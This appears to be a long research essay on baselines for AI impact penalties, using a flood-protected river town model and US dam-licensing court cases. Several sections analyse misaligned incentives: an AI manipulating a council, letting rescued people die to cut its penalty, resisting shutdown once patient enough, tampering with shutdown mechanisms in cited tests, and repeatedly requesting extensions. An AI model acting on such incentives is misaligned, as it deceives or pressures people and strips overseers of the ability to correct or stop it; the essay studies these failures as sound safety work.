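The case for this never-deployed baseline starts from the principle that a limit should not loosen because of what the limited party has done. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) builds a similar principle into a proposed insurance contract for AI agents. The contract charges for the risk that each action with outside consequences adds compared with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. It fixes the defaults in advance because the company running the agent could otherwise look at the charge first and then pick the default that made it smallest.

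Chen's contract fixes the rule for choosing the default, but not the world in which the default takes place. Even if "leave the gate open" stayed in the contract for ten years, the loss from it would rise from 10 to 90.3 units, because Chen calculates that loss from everything that has happened so far. To stop the drift, designers also have to fix the history used in that calculation.

Neither the AI's later actions nor people's reliance on it can change a baseline in which it was never switched on. In the post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong shows why this matters with the example of an AI that builds a second AI, leaves all the work to it, and does nothing from then on. Under the simplest stepwise baseline, the first AI's penalty falls to zero because the baseline also assumes that it does nothing. Under the fixed baseline, the second AI's effects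 count in full, provided the penalty measures the state of the world and not the first AI's own options. In the comments, Armstrong and a reader disagree about how far inaction rollouts would repair the stepwise version.

The never-deployed baseline also removes one motive for manipulation. Under the stepwise baseline, an AI that talked the council into scrapping every defense in year 0 could do 100 units of harm without penalty in year 1. Under the never-deployed baseline, the allowance would stay at 10 however persuasive the AI was. A comment on the post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* suggests a possible trade-off. Comparing with inaction at each step probably prevents offsetting but leaves an incentive to manipulate people, while comparing with inaction from the start can remove that incentive but allow offsetting.

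If the principle is right and the baseline doesn't depend on reliance, reliance can't loosen the limit. In the numerical model, the quicker way of stopping the flood, which does 50 units of harm for 1 extra unit of reward, now incurs a penalty of 40 every year, so the AI never uses it. A penalty on every change also works better with this baseline. Saving the town counts as a change of 10 units every year and the AI keeps a net reward of 10, so designers never have to lower the weight to keep the AI working.

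One might object to the principle itself, because a limit sometimes ought to loosen. By year 10, closing the gate is worth it even if this floods 40 units' worth of farmland, since the town would otherwise lose 90.3. But the fixed baseline gets this case right. With a penalty on losses alone, closing the gate carries a charge of 30 and earns 20, for a net of −10. Leaving it open carries a charge of 80.3, so the AI closes it. In year 0, leaving it open carries no charge, so the AI lets the pumps do the work. The AI can still do more harm when the town truly needs it to, because standing by has become expensive. (That expense causes trouble when someone wants to switch the AI off.)

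The allowance stays steady at 10 units if, without the AI, people would have kept their defenses exactly as they were. If the town would have improved them enough to cut its losses by 5% a year, the allowance would shrink to 6 by year 10. If the council would have sold the pumps anyway to pay for a stadium, the allowance would grow. Both changes to the allowance are legitimate because they have nothing to do with the AI.

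### Which world is the fixed one?

"Fixed" could refer to any of three baselines, and they behave very differently.

The starting-state baseline fixes the whole world as it was on the AI's first day, which has some advantages for a protective AI. The river was low that day, so keeping the town from flooding matches the baseline and carries no penalty, even when every change counts. The pumps were there too, so the AI has a reason to keep the town from losing them. But the AI would also have a reason to prevent every other change, as it did with the sushi. After fifty years, those changes would include most of the town's buildings, its businesses and nearly all of its children. Naiff and Goel drop this baseline from their review after a paragraph because they don't think that level of stagnation is desirable.

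The initial inaction baseline lets the world change, but it contains an idle AI that people may trust. Lindner and colleagues describe it as only slightly different from a baseline in which the AI was never deployed. They may be right for a threat that comes every year. The town in the baseline would lose some of its defenses in the first year, learn from the first serious flood that the AI does nothing, and start buying pumps again.

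The initial inaction baseline can still drift when threats are rare. If the river floods once in ten years, the town can't tell an idle AI from a vigilant one in the other nine. The town in the baseline would therefore keep shedding its defenses until the first flood, and by then it could be as helpless as the real town. In the version of the model with one large flood per decade, that flood would do 903 units of damage in the baseline, compared with 100 if the town had kept its original defenses. A protective AI is mostly meant for rare catastrophes, so this baseline may drift as far as the stepwise one in the cases that matter most.

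The never-deployed baseline avoids both problems, as long as it branches from real history early enough. Armstrong and Levinstein put the branching point at the AI's start signal. If the council sold its pumps when the mayor announced the project, a year before the signal, the pumps are missing from both the real world and the baseline. The baseline would have to branch before the announcement, and perhaps before anyone decided to build the AI.

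Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is on, and any visible impact comes from its decisions and not from its existence. This would narrow the gap between an idle AI and an absent one, but an AI that closes a flood gate every spring is hard to hide. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* draws the distinction more cleanly, by giving the world without an agent its own transition probabilities, separate from those for any action the agent could take. This allows for people behaving differently when they have no agent to rely on, though someone still has to find out what those probabilities are.

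### How would anyone know what the other world is like?

Nobody can observe what the town would be like if it had never had an AI, and that world becomes harder to imagine every year. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that when an AI acts continuously, a world where it had done nothing all along becomes more and more different from the real one, and so seems less relevant as a comparison. Krakovna also found it odd that the penalty should depend on how much time has passed since the AI started.

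The uncertainty grows over time. Suppose that, without the AI, the yearly loss would have risen or fallen by about 20% each year for reasons nobody can trace. After ten years, there would be roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure lay between 5.3 and 18.8 units. After fifty years, that range would be 2.4 to 41 units.

That is a wide range, but even the top of the fifty-year range is less than half of the 90.3 units that the stepwise baseline allows in year 10. The estimate may still be better than a more precise one of the wrong quantity. The stepwise forecast is also uncertain, since the town hasn't faced a flood alone in ten years.

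It is more worrying that the AI may make the estimate itself. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI calculates its own penalty using its own probabilities, and they worry about what would happen if it altered the part of itself that does this. If the penalty counts only losses, a lower estimate of how the world would fare without the AI lets it leave things worse without being penalized. The AI would therefore benefit from believing that the town could never have coped without it, and after fifty years few people could contradict it.

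Chance causes a further problem. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room where a human has a 10% chance of walking in and knocking over a vase. They want the AI to leave the human alone when this is going to happen, and to leave the vase alone when it isn't. An average over both possibilities gives the wrong answer in each case. In the river town, an average would let the AI cause 10 units of harm without penalty every year, including the nine years in ten when the river stays low and nobody would have lost anything.

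One proposed solution is to use the same random events in the baseline as in reality. This is simple in a computer simulation, but it is unclear how to do it anywhere else. It seems partly feasible for weather, because engineers can measure how much rain fell and estimate what it would have done to a town with pumps. It would be much harder for deliberate attacks, because the AI may have deterred the attackers.

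People might also have found another protector. Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that if their start signal failed, the operators would probably try again. The baseline would then be a world where the AI was switched on a day late, and it would contain nearly all of the reliance it was supposed to exclude.

Armstrong's *humans get different counterfactuals* offers a way around this. The AI's start signal passes through two gates. The first blocks it 1% of the time, and the second far less often, say one time in a million. The AI's baseline is the world in which the second gate blocks the signal, but the operators can't tell which gate blocked it. If the AI fails to start, they will be 99.99% confident that the first gate was responsible. A 1% risk is large enough for a council to plan for. It could commit to keeping the pumps and not trying to start the AI again for some years,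 and the AI's baseline would then contain a council that acts on this plan.

The method requires people to accept a real 1% chance of having no AI. Little is at stake in year 0, when the town would lose only 10 units without it. The risk is harder to accept in year 10 if a new AI is replacing an old one and the town has no other protection. The plan to go without an AI also has to last, because if the council bought a rival company's AI after five years, the baseline would again include a protector.

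It is debatable whether the baseline world should include a rival protective AI. It should if the aim is to find out what difference this particular AI made. But if the aim is to stop dependence from loosening the limits on AI, the comparison should be with a world that has no protective AI at all. This choice doesn't arise in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, because its model contains only one agent.

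Designers could avoid having to reconstruct the world without the AI later by forecasting it on the first day and keeping that forecast. Vika mentions a version of this in which designers calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a forecast of the AI's whole plan with a forecast of inaction. Later reliance on the AI can't change that penalty. But a limit set in year 0 may fit the town very badly in year 50.

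### What happens to everything the AI has saved?

The 10 units a year also depend on the town in the baseline repairing each year's damage before the next flood. If it repairs nothing, ten floods leave it 100 units poorer than the real town. An AI penalized only for losses could then destroy 100 units of property without penalty, because people would be no worse off than if they had never had it.

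The limit still loosens, because although reliance no longer affects it, the AI builds up credit for its past rescues. The principle about limits seems to forbid this just as clearly, since having saved ten houses doesn't permit a firefighter to burn one down.

How much credit builds up depends on how quickly people would have recovered without the AI. If the town would have repaired half of its outstanding damage each year, the credit would level off at 20 units. If it would have repaired 10% a year, the credit would approach 100. Deaths can't be reversed, so an AI that prevents deadly disasters would accumulate credit indefinitely. Even a measure that scored each kind of loss separately would not protect a rescued house, because the baseline counts it as already destroyed.

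Penalizing every change from the baseline removes the credit, but the AI is then penalized for as long as the bridge it saved in year 3 stands, which gives it a reason to let the river destroy the bridge. The result is much worse with people. Everyone the AI has saved from drowning counts as a change from a world in which they drowned, so the AI has a reason to let them die.

Krakovna replies that the task reward should prevent this. In the 2018 vase experiment, for example, designers could reward the AI for every moment the vase is whole, instead of once for taking it off the belt. If the standing bridge adds 8 units a year to the penalty, a reward of more than 8 units for each year it stands makes it worth keeping. Krakovna describes this as a division of labor in which the reward specifies what the AI should do and the penalty covers what it should not do.

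Rewarding a protective AI for a lasting condition, rather than for each rescue, also keeps it from benefiting when dangers recur. Krakovna said in the AXRP interview that the agent in an early version of the vase experiment kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to collect the reward each time. The fix was to arrange the belt so that the agent could never catch up with the vase. An AI rewarded for each flood it stops would similarly earn more if there were more floods, while one rewarded for each dry year would not.

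Lindner and colleagues raise three problems with the reply. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the AI ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Some tasks are never complete. An AI that keeps earning rewards after finishing a task has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

For a protective AI, completion is hard to define because the consequences of a rescue keep spreading. The designers may think of rewarding the standing bridge, but probably not the shop that opened because of the bridge or the children of a couple who met there. In the interview, Daniel Filan gave the example of an AI that cures cancer, after which people live longer and use the extra years in all sorts of ways. Krakovna conceded that it is difficult to specify all the good effects that follow from a task. Any effect missing from the reward remains a deviation from the baseline, and the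 AI has some reason to reverse it.

### Homes that exist because of the AI

Naiff and Goel warn that comparing with inaction from the start pushes an AI to reverse its past effects as far as possible, including those from before it was given an impact penalty, without considering what harm the reversal does. This warning is especially relevant when society has come to depend on the AI.

Suppose the reliable gate leads 900 families to build on the meadow, as the levee did in the earlier example. The town now has 1,000 homes but the baseline has 100, and the penalty gives the AI no reason to protect the extra 900. If the penalty counts every change, the extra homes add to it, and the AI could reduce it by letting the meadow flood. If the penalty counts only losses, neither the extra homes nor their destruction adds to it, because those homes don't exist in the baseline.

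After a few decades of successful flood protection, most of a riverside town may exist only because of the AI, so the never-deployed baseline would not protect it. The stepwise baseline may not protect it either, because that baseline fails to protect anything a flood would destroy today without the AI's help.

A measure could still count the flooding of the families' homes as a loss by comparing those homes with the houses they would have lived in without the AI. This works only for people who would have existed anyway and whom a forecaster could trace, so it leaves out anyone born later whose parents would not have met. Covering them also requires an ordinary rule against flooding people's homes, which applies whatever would have happened without the AI.

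The fixed baseline has one clear advantage, which is that it keeps counting past losses. Suppose the penalty scores the town's own defenses separately. By year 5, these are 60.5 units below the baseline, and the AI's penalty is that much higher every year until they recover. If the AI helps the town buy back its pumps, the extra penalty disappears. Under the stepwise baseline, the same help either went unrewarded or was penalized.

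The incentive may even be too strong. If the decline ran its full course, these extra penalties would total about 579 units over the first ten years, compared with total rewards of 200. An AI that could foresee this would look for ways to keep people in practice, perhaps by leaving small floods to the pump crew. If it found none, it would score higher by never protecting the town. It might also incur a smaller penalty by stopping the council from selling the pumps, which is interference the town may not welcome.

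### An AI that ties its own hands

A more technical objection, from Armstrong, is that impact penalties can make an AI's preferences inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. Other parties could exploit such an AI, and its designers would find it harder to predict.

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button and is penalized for changing how easily it could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The direct route to the blue button takes the robot from seven squares away from the red one to three. If the ability to reach a button falls by 10% for every step of distance (a figure chosen for illustration), that ability rises from 0.48 to 0.73, and the robot is penalized for the difference. If the robot can stop itself from moving south for a while, it can take the direct route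 without being able to reach the red button any faster than before, which reduces the penalty. It will therefore give up some reward to restrict itself, even though it had no reason to press the red button.

The objection applies to the stepwise, initial inaction and starting-state baselines. In the last two, the imaginary robot stays where it started, seven squares from the red button, and the real robot gains by making sure that it can't do better than the imaginary one. But Armstrong later traced the fault to the deviation measure. The fault appears when the penalty depends on what the AI *could* do with its available actions, as it does in attainable utility preservation.

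If the penalty depends only on the state of the world, such as how much flood damage the town has suffered, it is an ordinary reward function, and the AI has no reason to bind itself. That holds for all three baselines, and it should also hold for the never-deployed baseline, because that baseline doesn't depend on the AI's choices. Even then, bolting the gate open both changes the world and restricts what the AI can do later, so whether the AI has bound itself depends partly on how we describe the action.

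The objection therefore supports measuring people's losses instead of the AI's options, but it doesn't count against fixing the baseline. It is also separate from Armstrong's complaint about the car at the red light. If the penalty is based on the state of the world, the car's computer can predict that running the light won't be penalized, so it has no incentive to restrain itself, although its designers would want to restrain it.

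### Switching the AI off in year 10

The most serious objection concerns shutdown. Suppose people decide in year 10 to switch the AI off, perhaps because they have found a flaw in it. The town then loses 90.3 units in the next flood, compared with 10 in the baseline where the AI was never deployed, so allowing the shutdown counts as an impact of 80.3.

| Year of shutdown | Loss that year | Penalty with the never-deployed baseline | Penalty with the stepwise baseline |
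|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 43.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 70.5 | 60.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 90.3 | 80.3 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the AI is never penalized for doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives this as one of its reasons for choosing that baseline. Under the fixed baseline, a shutdown is penalty-free only at the beginning, and in this model the penalty grows every year. The penalty is accurate, because a shutdown in year 10 would do the town great harm. But people want to be able to switch off an AI even when it thinks they are wrong, and under the fixed baseline its reason to disagree grows with their dependence.

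Whether the AI has a reason to *resist* depends on several further assumptions.

The AI incurs the penalty of 80.3 only if the penalty counts what happens after the AI stops. Stopping would also end its reward of 20 a year, whether or not the penalty continues, so it might have a reason to stay on under either baseline. If the penalty does continue, the fixed baseline adds to that reason.

The penalty must also measure what happens to people, because measuring the AI's own options can reverse the result. An AI that was never switched on has no options, so switching it off brings it closer to the never-deployed baseline. Turner pointed out the opposite problem in a comment on Vika's post about comparing with the current state. A running AI that can avoid shutdown would lose most of its options by allowing shutdown, so such a penalty strongly discourages it. The starting-state baseline has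 the same problem if the AI was already running at the start.

The AI must be able to do something about the shutdown, and resistance must cost it less than giving in. Disabling an off switch is a change to the world too, and a good penalty would count it. Suppose resistance carries a one-time penalty of 500 units and always succeeds, and that the penalty counts only losses. An AI that keeps running earns 20 a year. One that accepts the shutdown has a penalty of 80.3 a year instead, so it is 100.3 a year worse off. Let γ (gamma) be how much the AI values a unit of reward next year compared with one now. The AI resists if

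100.3 / (1 − γ) > 500,

which means that γ must be above about 0.80. Under the stepwise baseline it would lose only the 20 a year, and γ would have to be above 0.96. In this example, then, the fixed baseline gives less patient AIs a reason to resist as well.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. For any chance of shutdown and any finite cost of confrontation, there is a level of patience above which a misaligned agent gains by confronting people. The paper excludes agents that value being off more than running as an unnatural case. But designers of low-impact AI are aiming for that case, since they want an agent that is at least indifferent to being off.

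The figure of 0.80 also assumes that the town never rebuilds. If the town could restore its defenses after two years, the 80.3 would apply only twice, and the AI would resist only if γ were above about 0.94. That is close to the stepwise figure, so the AI is easier to switch off when the town can rebuild quickly.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models tampered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. These models had no impact penalty, which suggests that an unfinished task can be enough to make a model interfere with shutdown. A protective AI's task is never finished, so it could interfere for the same reason, whatever its baseline. The tests don't show that the models wanted to survive, and they didn't test any choice of baseline.

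Exempting shutdown from the penalty would remove the 80.3 units, but the AI would still lose 20 a year in rewards. The exemption would also remove the AI's reason to prepare people for its absence, which is one of the better effects of the fixed baseline. Under the fixed baseline, an AI that expects to stop in year 10 can lower its penalty by helping the town rebuild first. It might ask for two more years so that the crew can learn to run the new pumps, and that could be good advice. But it might repeat the request each time the extension ends, and a town without pumps would find it hard to refuse.

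## How have regulators chosen between a past and a present baseline?

Dam owners in the United States have to ask for extensions too. Most non-federal hydroelectric dams need a license from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the license expires after a few decades. By then the dam has reshaped the river, and towns and factories rely on it. When the owner applies for a new license, FERC has to choose a baseline for judging another thirty or forty years of the dam.

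The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. Suppose 1,000 salmon a year swam up a river before anyone dammed it, and 100 do today. Even without the dam, fishing and logging would have cut the number to 600. The dam's owner now offers to build a better fish ladder, which would raise the current number to 110.

| River used for comparison | Salmon per year | Apparent effect of the new license |
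|---|---|---|
| The river before the dam | 1,000 | −890 |
| Today's river if nobody had built the dam | 600 | −490 |
| Today's river with the dam | 100 | +10 |

The first two rows correspond to the starting-state and never-deployed baselines. In the third row, the dam is part of the baseline, so the new license appears to benefit the salmon slightly. The more salmon the dam has already killed, the fewer are left for the new license to harm. If the dam had wiped them out entirely, its license could be renewed indefinitely with no apparent harm to them.

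### The McKenzie River

This dispute reached the courts over two small hydroelectric projects on the McKenzie River in Oregon, which had operated since 1911 and 1930. Their canals divert water around about 13 miles of the river. In 1997, FERC gave the local utility a new 40-year license. Conservation groups and Oregon's wildlife department objected that FERC had used the existing river as its baseline. They wanted FERC to reconstruct what the river basin would be like today if the projects had never been there, which amounts to a never-deployed baseline.

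Wardlaw (1999), in *American Rivers v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, explained why the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted FERC's use of a present baseline. The Federal Power Act does not mention a baseline, so under Chevron deference, the doctrine of the time, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency. FERC doubted that studying the river as it was before a 50-year-old project would produce useful information, because land use, water quality, fish species and the shape of the river had all changed. FERC could also require improvements without such a study, and the new license called for more water in the bypassed stretches and a new screen to keep fish out of a canal.

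The court also had to decide what "no action" meant. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, and a full study must include the alternative of taking no action. For a new dam, no action means the dam isn't built. But when an existing dam's license expires, the owner can keep operating on the old terms, one year at a time, until FERC decides, so the court accepted that "no action" meant the dams kept running. Refusing a license would itself be an action and would require a further step, such as a federal takeover or the removal of the dams.

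The argument about useless information is weaker than it looks, because much of it concerns the river of fifty years ago, whereas the challengers had asked about today's river without the projects. Wardlaw briefly considered that version and replied that it would at best describe the cumulative effect of past changes. But that was close to what the challengers wanted FERC to count. When the judges amended the Ninth Circuit's *American Rivers v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1999) in January 2000, they reworded their account of the challengers' case to say that FERC was ignoring continuing harm from the projects' operation.

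The challengers won on a different point, which did not depend on the baseline. FERC had rejected or modified some of the fish passages that the Interior Department prescribed, and the court held that FERC had no power to do so. It had to include the passages as prescribed or refuse the license.

### Does the choice of baseline matter at all?

A few months later, another appeals court suggested that the dispute was overblown. Stone Dam in Maine, which dates from 1899, had left 4.5 miles of the Penobscot River's West Branch with little more than leakage. The Interior Department wanted FERC to require a steady flow there. FERC refused because replacing the lost electricity would cost about $916,000 a year and it expected only a modest benefit to fish.

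In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Randolph, 2000), the D.C. Circuit upheld FERC's decision to use the present river as its baseline. Randolph wrote that the animals of 1899 were "long gone" and that the baseline issue had "the whiff of a red herring". He reasoned that if FERC fully examines the options, it doesn't matter whether it calls a healthier river a benefit or a damaged one a cost. Using the present baseline, FERC had accepted twelve of the Interior Department's fourteen recommended improvements.

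Randolph is right that the baseline doesn't matter when choosing between options. If one license would leave 110 salmon and another 150, the second is better by 40 whether the baseline is 100 or 1,000. The baseline would also cancel out in an impact penalty that simply subtracted the actual state from the baseline, because it would be the same for every action open to the AI at that moment. But such a penalty would reward the AI for every improvement, so it would not limit impact.

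The choice of baseline affects how options compare when a rule treats harm above the baseline differently from harm below it. In the numerical model, suppose the AI can stop the flood in two ways, one that does 20 units of harm and one that does 80. If only harm above the baseline is penalized, the penalties in year 0 are 10 and 70. In year 10, both are zero, because the town would lose 90.3 units without help. Legal thresholds work similarly. NEPA requires a full environmental impact statement only if a project's effects may be significant, so an agency that uses an already damaged river as its baseline may never have to make the thorough comparison that Randolph's argument depends on.

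### A slow slide on the Columbia

The Endangered Species Act sets such a threshold by requiring federal agencies to make sure their actions are not likely to jeopardize the survival of a protected species. Before acting, they consult one of two wildlife agencies, which states its conclusion in a document called a biological opinion.

In 2000, the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that the federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers, operated as planned, would jeopardize eight kinds of salmon and steelhead. In 2004, it concluded that they would not, because it had changed the baseline for comparison. It did not point to any improvement in the fish or in the dams' effects on them.

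The new baseline included the dams and a hypothetical way of running them that was supposedly the best possible for fish. But it also included much of the work of flood control, irrigation and power generation, because the agency treated that work as something the operators had no choice about. Most of the harm was then on both sides of the comparison, so the difference was small. The agency would consider how close the fish already were to extinction only if the difference was large enough.

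In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the baseline should include the existence of the dams but not their operation. Congress had told the operators to control floods and produce power but had let them decide how, so the court held them responsible for those decisions. The court also objected that including operations in the baseline would let an agency gradually destroy a species as long as each step was modest, which it called a "slow slide into oblivion".

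Suppose a river has 1,000 fish and a rule lets each new license reduce the current number by 10%. Twenty licenses can each follow this rule and together leave only about 122 fish. If the rule instead requires at least 400 fish to remain, eight licenses leave about 430, and the regulator has to refuse the ninth.

The ruling required something like the second calculation. The agency had to add the new harm to the harm already done and ask whether the species could survive and recover. A worse baseline therefore leaves less room for new harm. This is almost the opposite of an impact penalty, which subtracts the baseline and so allows more harm when the baseline is worse.

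The court also rejected one baseline set in the past. To judge damage to habitat, the agency had also compared the habitat with its condition when the species first received protection, and had found no problem. The court dismissed this test because the law is meant to improve the condition of endangered species, and they were already in trouble on that date. The value of a fixed baseline depends on conditions at the date chosen. If a town had let its pumps rust for twenty years before it deployed a protective AI, a starting-state baseline would treat rusted pumps as the standard to maintain.

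The case also involved dependence. Almost all the sockeye salmon left in the Snake River came from hatcheries. The agency relied on hatcheries to replace fish that the dams would kill, although it had found that the longer the sockeye depended on hatcheries, the harder it would be to re-establish a wild population. The court faulted the agency for not considering how more years of dependence would affect the chance of recovery. A yearly review of a protective AI should likewise consider how more years of dependence would affect the pump crew.

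### The Coosa River

The D.C. Circuit returned to the subject in a case about seven hydroelectric developments on the Coosa River, mostly in Alabama. The oldest date from the 1920s. In 2013, FERC gave the Alabama Power Company a new 30-year license for all seven, after finding that renewal would not significantly affect the environment. The Fish and Wildlife Service agreed that no protected species was in jeopardy. In its biological opinion, the Service acknowledged that the dams had changed the river forever and had probably helped drive several species extinct, but said that the review could not take those historic effects into account.

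Millett and Sentelle (2018), in *American Rivers v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, explained why the court threw out the license. The government's own definition of the baseline included the past and present effects of human activity, and the dams were still causing damage by slowing the water and burying the riverbed in sediment. The Service had also predicted that operations could kill or harm every member of several protected mussel and snail species in some stretches, but had not explained how this was compatible with a finding of no jeopardy.

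The government replied that these animals had lived in degraded conditions since at least 1964 and that the new license would improve them (the +10 in the salmon table). The court answered that an agency could not adequately judge jeopardy by calling a continuing harm part of the baseline and then leaving it out of the analysis. FERC's NEPA review had the same fault, because it gave little attention to how past damage would combine with another thirty years of operation.

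FERC had also weakened a limit by narrowing when it applied. The license originally required at least 4 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per liter of water at all times. At the company's request, FERC changed the license to require this only when water was being released, chiefly to generate power. Those periods generally made up less than 20% of the year, but mussels also need oxygen when the turbines are idle. A penalty that covers only an AI's actions would similarly miss harm that occurs when the AI doesn't act.

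The decision seems to conflict with the earlier two, but the judges required FERC to count the damage already done when judging how much more harm the Coosa could withstand. They never said it had to compare the Coosa with an undammed river. In the McKenzie case, FERC had devoted part of its study to cumulative effects, and the challengers did not dispute that part. *DC Circuit Sinks FERC Hydro License* (2018), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests another way to reconcile the cases: existing conditions may be an adequate baseline under the Federal Power Act but not under the two environmental laws. It adds that the two courts may simply disagree.

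### The American rules in 2025 and 2026

The definition of the baseline in endangered-species reviews has changed from one administration to the next. Officials rewrote it in 2019. According to the Federal Register, the government proposed revising the rules again in 2023, partly to clarify the term, and adopted a new version in 2024. The Wildlife Society's *Agency's Move Likely to Ignore Indirect Wildlife Impacts* describes a more recent proposal to return to the 2019 wording. The 2019 and 2024 versions both count the effects of existing facilities as part of the baseline if an agency has no discretion to change them, so the argument from the Columbia about what operators can choose still matters.

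On March 30, 2026, a federal district court struck down other parts of the consultation rules. One of these had let agencies ask whether a project reduced the value of a species' critical habitat "as a whole", according to *Recent Developments Under FESA Section 7* (2026), a summary by the consulting firm Environmental Science Associates. The judge thought this allowed piecemeal destruction, much as the Ninth Circuit had feared in 2008. The ruling also restored the older definition of a project's effects, which contained its own description of the baseline, so it may be unclear for a while which description applies. The final rules from July, covered in the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Significant Final Revisions to Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2026), deal with other matters, such as the meaning of "harm".

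The legal support for the dam cases has changed as well. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright*. It left earlier decisions standing, so the McKenzie ruling wasn't automatically overturned, but a court considering the question afresh would have to decide for itself what the Federal Power Act requires. In 2025, the White House withdrew the NEPA regulations on cumulative effects that the Coosa decision had relied on, and the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about the scope of environmental reviews. The part of the Coosa decision that rests on NEPA is probably weaker as a result.

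### Do people forget what the river was like?

A baseline can also drift in people's memories. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts from a lower level, so nobody notices the full loss. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark, and urged scientists to treat such stories as data.

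Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. Part of the gap in catches could have arisen without a decline in grouper, since someone who has fished for fifty years has had more chances of an exceptional day, and fishers may exaggerate old catches.

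To show that people have forgotten something, researchers also need independent evidence of what changed. Sarah Papworth and colleagues made this point in 2009 and compared the memories of 50 people in a Yorkshire village with bird records. They found signs that younger people didn't know about earlier conditions and that some people had forgotten changes they had lived through. Both studies had small samples. They make it plausible that people lose track of slow declines, but they don't show how often this leads a regulator to set a weaker limit.

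Old records can correct such memories. Loren McClenachan used photographs of anglers with their catches in Key West, Florida, to estimate that the average trophy fish shrank from about 20 kilograms in 1956 to 2.3 kilograms in 2007. A river town could likewise record how fast its crew got the pumps running in each year's drill.

### From dams to a protective AI

Working out what a river was like before it was dammed is hard, but old surveys usually exist, and there is often a similar undammed river nearby. A town can likewise record its defenses before it deploys an AI, and later compare itself with towns without one. If one AI protects the whole world, there is no other society to compare with. People's skills and habits for handling floods without an AI also leave fewer traces than a fish population does.

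People, like fish, can come to depend on dams. Many dams control floods, and towns may build below them just as they build behind levees. FERC considered this in the McKenzie case, where it noted that dams serve many purposes besides power and that removing one can do harm. But regulators can count the damage a dam has done without tearing it down. The Coosa decision canceled a license but did not require removing any dams, and the law provides for temporary licenses on the old terms while FERC reconsiders.

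That arrangement would be risky to apply to a protective AI. When a dam regulator does nothing, the dam keeps running, whereas "doing nothing" in an impact penalty means that the AI stops acting. If the government licensed protective AIs as it licenses dams, any delay would leave the AI running while people's own defenses kept declining. A 30-year license would be far too long, since the town in the numerical model loses most of its own defenses within five years.

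Probably the most useful idea in these cases is to add past damage to the total instead of subtracting it. By year 10, the town has lost 80.3 units of protection. Regulators who treated that loss as the courts treated the lost salmon would give the AI less freedom to do further harm, because the town could bear less. The AI could still close the gate, since the 2008 ruling allows an agency to reduce the danger to a species already in jeopardy, but not to increase it. The analogy with salmon is imperfect because the town voted to sell its own pumps.

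A court can also use two reference points for different purposes. It can accept an existing dam as given when deciding what the operator could do differently, and still count the dam's past damage when deciding how much more harm the river can take. An impact penalty usually uses one baseline for both purposes. Designers could calculate two, but they would have to decide in advance which should prevail when they conflict, and the AI would apply that decision at every step without a judge to hear opposing arguments.

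## Which other rules could keep the limit steady?

An AI that calculates its own limit at every step has no judge to consult, so it needs a rule that works as well in year 10 as in year 0. In the numerical model, a good rule would keep unpenalized harm near 10 units a year while still leading the AI to close the gate when the river rises. The never-deployed baseline comes close, but it depends on a world nobody can observe and gives the AI a growing reason to object to a shutdown. Other rules might avoid those two problems.

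### Starting again after each reward

Vika's compromise between the two inaction baselines restarts the comparison whenever the AI earns a reward for its task. The agent on its way to the store would then have a reason to close the door, and the agent that saved the vase would gain nothing by putting it back on the belt. An inaction rollout at each restart accounts for delayed damage.

A protective AI earns its reward by averting a disaster. After the first flood, the baseline includes the bridge the AI saved, as designers want, but it also includes the loss of the pumps. If a flood comes every year, the baseline resets every year, and the unpenalized harm rises from 10 units to 90.3 by year 10, exactly as it does under stepwise inaction. The AI also has no reason to repair the erosion from earlier years.

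Vika assumes that rewards are rare, and a longer gap between them helps in one case. Suppose the river floods once a decade and people in the baseline know that the AI has stopped working. They have ten years to rebuild their original defenses, so they lose 100 units in each flood. But if they can't tell that the AI is idle, they keep neglecting their defenses and lose 903 units in the first flood and 990 in the second.

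The reset also conflicts with another remedy from the same post, which is to reward the AI for keeping a task done, for example for every day the town stays dry. Vika prefers this remedy and offers the reset for tasks where it isn't feasible. If designers used both, the baseline would restart every day and would hardly differ from stepwise inaction.

### An AI that gives notice

Naiff and Goel point out that a do-nothing baseline leads to harm in any task where a sudden interruption is harmful. Designers could instead use an imagined orderly withdrawal as the baseline, in which the AI announces today that it will leave, keeps protecting people while they rebuild, and then stops.

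Suppose people can restore 20 percentage points of protection a year once they know they will need it.

| Year of the notice | Share that own defenses would stop | Years needed to rebuild | Yearly loss after an orderly withdrawal | Loss that year if the AI stops at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 72% | 0.9 | 10 | 28 |
| 3 | 46% | 2.2 | 10 | 53.9 |
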